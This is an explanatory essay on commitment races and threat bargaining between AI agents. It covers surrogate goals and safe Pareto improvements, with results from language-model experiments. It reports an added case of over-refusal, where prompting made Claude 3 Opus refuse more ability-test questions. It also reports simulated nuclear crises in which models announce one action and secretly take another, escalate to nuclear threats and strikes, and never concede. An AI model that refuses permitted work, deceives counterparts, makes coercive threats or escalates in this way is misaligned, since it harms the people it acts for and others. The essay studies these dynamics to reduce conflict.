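*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), disputes the idea that agents have to hurry to commit. It deals mainly with acausal bargaining, where one agent learns of another's commitment by simulating that agent. An agent can avoid being influenced by making its own commitment before it runs the simulation. It can take as long as it likes to choose a sensible commitment, and when it later sees a threat, it can't give in because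 it has already committed.

The two sides might still make incompatible commitments, so the post proposes a way to limit the damage. Suppose each commits to taking 51% of a pie. Each also commits to destroying anything the other takes beyond 49%, plus another half a percentage point for every point its own final share falls below 51%. Both end up with 47%, and only 6% of the pie is lost.

But the losses grow quickly. If each side demanded 60% under the same kind of rule, each would end up with 20%. If X demanded 99% and Y demanded 50%, X would get 25% and Y would get nothing. That is better for X than the end of the world, but Y chooses its own punishment and could still threaten to destroy everything.

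A few days after posting, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author's solution requires agents to stand firm even against "rocks", which are agents that make an ultimatum and cannot change their minds. But an agent might do better by yielding to any rock that became one without knowing about this exception. The exception seems safe because it cannot tempt anyone to become a rock on purpose. But if agents make it, becoming a rock can be a winning strategy for those who don't know that it is, and the race may return. The author still thought the pie rule might stop small overlaps from escalating into disaster.

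DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, had already argued that greater intelligence doesn't necessarily prevent such conflicts. Intelligence helps when all parties want the same outcome and need a way to reach it, for example by each promising to cooperate if the others do. In bargaining, the parties want different outcomes, and each faces opponents whose abilities may be growing too. Even agents that know a fight would be wasteful may rationally risk one if they are confident enough that the other side will back down.

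DiGiovanni also examines the proposal that everyone should demand a fair share and reject unfair demands in proportion to their unfairness. This would work if nearly all agents adopted the policy, or if the rest adjusted to those that did. But an agent that follows the policy refuses to adjust to anyone else's demands because it fears exploitation, and its opponents may refuse for the same reason. He sees no guarantee that capable agents will converge on one way of bargaining, since they may have learned from dealing with different opponents.

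Yudkowsky also proposes that parties who cannot agree should make a series of fallback offers, each slightly worse for both, until they reach a deal. DiGiovanni imagines an aligned AI, Friendly, offering this procedure to a misaligned one, Clippy. Clippy may decline because it expects Friendly to demand more once failing to agree does less damage. Friendly would have to prove that its demands would be the same with or without the procedure, which may be hard to verify.

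DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict. More agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one, so aggressive demands are usually riskier. This argument is less reassuring about Y, because Y risks only its 0.01.

When a commenter asked why people shouldn't leave these problems to future AIs, he replied that early AIs might get into commitment races before they were good at reasoning about such races. He added that humans might make bad decisions about commitments first and lock the AIs into them. He also thought it plausible that people need to start early on making cooperative commitments credible, because an AI may not have time to do so once it is under pressure to bargain.

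## Remedies from the Center on Long-Term Risk and tests on language models

A majority that can neither disarm a threatener nor deter it without major sacrifices can still try to make failed talks less destructive. The Center on Long-Term Risk has worked on this for years. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) set out its agenda for preventing wars, coercion and other harmful failures of cooperation between powerful AI systems.

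One of Clifton's examples is a simulated war. Two countries dispute a territory worth d to each. The first would win a war with probability p, and fighting would cost each side c, so their expected payoffs are pd − c and (1 − p)d − c. If both trust a simulator that gives the same odds as a real war, they can let it decide who gets the territory. Each side then keeps its chance of winning but avoids the cost of fighting, so the expected payoffs become pd and (1 − p)d. For a territory worth 100, a 70% chance of winning and a cost of 20, they rise from 50 and 10 to 70 and 30.

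### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal does something similar for threats. It is an added goal that doesn't matter to the agent's principal (the person or group it acts for) and is meant to draw threats away from what the principal cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post.

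In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Bob threatens to kill Alice unless she gives him money. Alice makes herself care strongly that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across exists. Bob can now threaten to make such a sphere instead. If Alice refuses and he carries out the threat, she loses nothing she originally cared about.

Bob will switch to threatening the surrogate only if that works as well as threatening Alice's life. Alice therefore has to concede to threats against the surrogate exactly as often as she would to equally credible and costly threats against her life. Conceding less often would send Bob back to death threats, and conceding more often would attract more extortion. Baumann also wants the surrogate to be something that rarely matters otherwise, so that Alice doesn't waste money searching for platinum spheres.

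In the 99-to-1 world, X could build an AI that dreads the sphere as much as the end of the world. Suppose that making the sphere would use up Y's entire 1%, so that it costs Y as much as destroying the world. Once Y has made a binding threat to get half the world, the expected shares are:

| How often X concedes | X's share if Y threatens the world | X's share if Y threatens to make the sphere | Y's share in either case |
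|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half the time | 0.25 | 0.745 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |

If X concedes half the time, it loses 0.74 on average when Y threatens the world. The surrogate prevents the 0.495 loss from destruction, but not the 0.245 loss from conceding. If X always concedes, the surrogate prevents none of the loss. X also can't adopt the surrogate and then stop conceding, because Y would return to threatening the world.

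Surrogate goals reduce the damage from executed threats but do not return what the majority concedes. The concessions remain because surrogate goals are designed to preserve Y's bargaining power, so that Y has no reason to resist them. In Carlsmith's terms, they make the conflict less wasteful, but strategy-stealing still fails. Baumann accepts this limit and notes that people can combine surrogate goals with other measures against extortion.

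Matching the two threats may also be difficult. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that a threatener may have private information about how hard each threat is to carry out. Bob might know an easy way to kill Alice, and so prefer the original threat even though Alice thinks she has matched the two. She could make the surrogate more attractive to threaten, but this would weaken her bargaining position.

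*Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models this drawback with Nash's bargaining rule. If a threat is carried out, the target loses T and the threatener loses C. Under the rule, the target pays α(T − C)/2, where α is the threat's credibility, from 0 to 1. For a fully credible threat with losses of 100 for the target and 20 for the threatener, the payment is 40. A surrogate that reduces the threatener's loss to 10 is a safer decoy, but it raises the payment to 45.

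Baumann also worries that people often judge what an agent values by watching what it does. An agent that devotes no resources to its surrogate goal gives threateners little reason to believe it has that goal. AI systems might avoid this problem if others could inspect their goals directly.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalised the idea in 2022. They considered principals who send delegates to play a game for them but cannot assign probabilities to how the delegates will play. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. The parties do not have to agree on what deal would be fair.

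The Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 agenda is about SPIs. Christiano gave it significant input, which, according to the acknowledgements, does not imply his full endorsement. In one example, agents A and B negotiate over the values of a future AI. A demands a 50% share. B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so B triggers the device.

Under the proposed SPI, A still demands 50% and B still demands 80%. But each also commits to trying to take over by force, without doomsday devices, if their demands clash and the other has made the same commitment. They may still fight, but each has some chance of winning. Because the demands stay the same, the SPI itself doesn't make either side easier to exploit or a clash more likely.

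Y would have good reason to reject this particular fallback in the 99-to-1 world. In the earlier example, X has a 99% chance of winning a war that destroys a fifth of everything, which gives X an expected 0.792. That is more than the 0.5 it keeps by conceding, so an X that could count on the fallback would never concede. Y would want a fallback that is no better for X than conceding.

### When each side would agree

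An SPI makes everyone at least as well off once they all use it, but each party still has to want to use it. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) studied when parties would want to. In their model, each party submits a computer program that can read the other's code before acting.

Their example is a pair of AI assistants arranging a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, the meeting doesn't happen and both principals get nothing. Each assistant may insist on its principal's favourite slot because it expects the other to yield. Programs that renegotiate would detect the clash and switch to the third slot.

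DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that each party does at least as well, by its own estimate, with a program that renegotiates as with one that doesn't. The main condition is that each party is certain the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate, for example by bargaining harder. To show that the parties actually use such programs, the researchers also assume that a party renegotiates when it expects to do equally well either way.

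The parties might still disagree about which improvement to adopt, recreating the original bargaining problem. To avoid this, each party's program can specify a set of acceptable outcomes that depends on the other's program, and the parties take an efficient outcome from the overlap. Under similar assumptions about punishment, each party then gets at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome of the original game. The third slot gives each principal exactly this minimum.

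Suppose the only efficient outcomes for X and Y are the 99-to-1 split and the even split. X's minimum is then 0.5 and Y's is 0.01. If they clash, a fallback that gives each side its minimum would leave 49% of the world unused, which is much better than destroying all of it. But X would get no more than if it had conceded. If the efficient outcomes also included each side taking everything, both minimums would be zero and the guarantee would be worthless.

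A soft fallback may also encourage tougher demands. With minimums of 0.5 and 0.01, X loses nothing by refusing and Y loses nothing by threatening. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, where insurance makes people less careful. It therefore considers requiring each party to make the same demands it would have made if the other had not joined the SPI. A stricter version would require the demands the party would have made if it had known in advance that the other would not join. For example, an agent that always demands 60% meets the weaker condition, but fails the stricter one if it would have demanded only 50% had it known that no SPI was available.

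Oesterheld also objects that showing a modified strategy beats the original does not show that it beats every alternative. He calls this a gap in the justification for SPIs. X may do better with a surrogate goal than without one if it keeps conceding at the same rate, but it could also consider refusing all threats. One possible answer is to adopt the surrogate goal first and decide on other commitments afterwards, when the agent making those decisions also cares about the surrogate. Another is to find SPIs that work for any set of original strategies, as DiGiovanni and colleagues tried to do.

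Their results also assume that the parties choose programs independently and can check exactly how each program would have responded to others. A Y that announces its threat before X chooses does not fit this model. Unpublished work by the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that the central argument holds without independent choices, but the Center has not yet checked this precisely.

The group expects capable AIs to use SPIs by default, but worries that early mistakes could prevent this. For instance, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed all the humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal.

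### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) reported the first experiments on surrogate goals in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. They tried to make language models respond to a threat to burn money exactly as they would to a threat against their user. They tested models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all now several generations old.

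GPT-4 generated 101 scenarios, which the researchers filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to pay for a listing in its directory. The company's ordinary threat is to spend a certain amount spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant, and its surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also has a pointless version, such as a threat to spend the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

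The researchers first had to produce a baseline worth copying. In early trials some models never gave in, which would have made the task trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers therefore instructed the models to ignore harmless threats but yield to sufficiently harmful and credible ones. They then sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often each model gave in, and compared four methods:

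- **Prompting:** the model receives an explanation of surrogate goals and an instruction to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** further training teaches GPT-3.5 to answer surrogate threats as it would answer ordinary ones.
- **Three-step scaffolding:** one query detects a surrogate threat, a second translates it into an ordinary threat, and a third asks for a response to the translation.
- **Scaffolding with fine-tuned translation:** the same procedure, with a model trained to do the second step.

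The three scaffolding queries are separate, so when the model decides whether to give in, its input doesn't show that the actual threat was harmless. If detection and translation worked perfectly, the model would respond to both kinds of threat the same way.

Fine-tuning matched the baseline best, three-step scaffolding was almost as close, and prompting did much worse. The researchers measured the match by the average squared difference in the probability of giving in, where a value of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about three percentage points. Scaffolding worked poorly on GPT-3.5, which refused so many translations that it produced usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on its own answers worked better than fine-tuning it on answers from the stronger GPT-4.

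Scaffolding had the fewest side effects. The researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which a model could prevent money from burning but nobody was threatening to burn it. Ideally, the surrogate goal would not affect these decisions. Scaffolding shifted the models' choices by about 1–5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. Prompting shifted them by a little over 5 points when the models reasoned in writing first and by more than 10 when they didn't.

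Fine-tuning and scaffolding also barely changed responses to ordinary threats, and had little or no effect on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Prompting changed those responses more. It also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some ability tests, apparently because the model refused more questions, but had no such effect on GPT-4.

These results show that developers can give a model a fairly precise surrogate goal without retraining it. But the models could only give in or refuse, and the threats were fixed text, so no threatener had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate or target the original goal instead. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract using each kind of threat, which would test whether the surrogate leaves bargaining power unchanged.

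### Do dispositions change outcomes?

Other experiments bear on Christiano's original worry that equal resources need not bring equal results. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player had private values for most of the colours, so trades could benefit both sides. The researchers then replayed the games from the same starting positions with groups of language models and groups of Bayesian agents, which are programs that estimate the other players' values from the trades those players accept or reject.

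The Bayesian groups achieved 74–80% of the largest possible total gain, compared with 54–69% for people and GPT-4o and 42–45% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered and were often rejected. People tended to propose trading equal numbers of chips. The language models made generous offers, sometimes giving five chips for one, which other models usually accepted.

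Bargaining style clearly affected how much value the groups created. But each group contained only people, only models or only Bayesian agents, so the experiment doesn't show that a tough bargainer would take more from a generous one. Players also couldn't threaten to destroy chips.

Threats were central to Project Kahn, a simulated nuclear crisis that the Center on Long-Term Risk names as a possible setting for future tests. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

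GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against the other models when there was no deadline, despite having the larger nuclear arsenal. It usually held back, and its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. In games with a deadline, it became far more aggressive and won six of eight. Payne concludes that military power mattered only when opponents believed a model would use it. But the games with deadlines also used different crisis scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change, and the number of games is small.

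The models' willingness to escalate did not make their threats reliably effective. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged from threats to strikes. No model ever chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. If X behaved like these models, Y would rarely get its half of the world, but the conflict would often destroy the world.

Even so, these rates are weak evidence about agents that can bind themselves. A model in Payne's game could always back down after a threat, and its opponent had to guess whether it would. If Y could make a verifiable commitment, X wouldn't have to guess. X might then be more likely to concede, or it might refuse just as often, with fatal results. The theory of SPIs also requires agents to inspect each other's code and make commitments that depend on it, which these models couldn't do.

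The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether models have the more basic ability to recognise when a commitment would rule out an SPI. It will look for models that recommend irreversible commitments too hastily or misunderstand what an SPI is, first in conversations and later in negotiations between agents. The Center thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes cases, and is unsure how well results from current models will apply to future ones.
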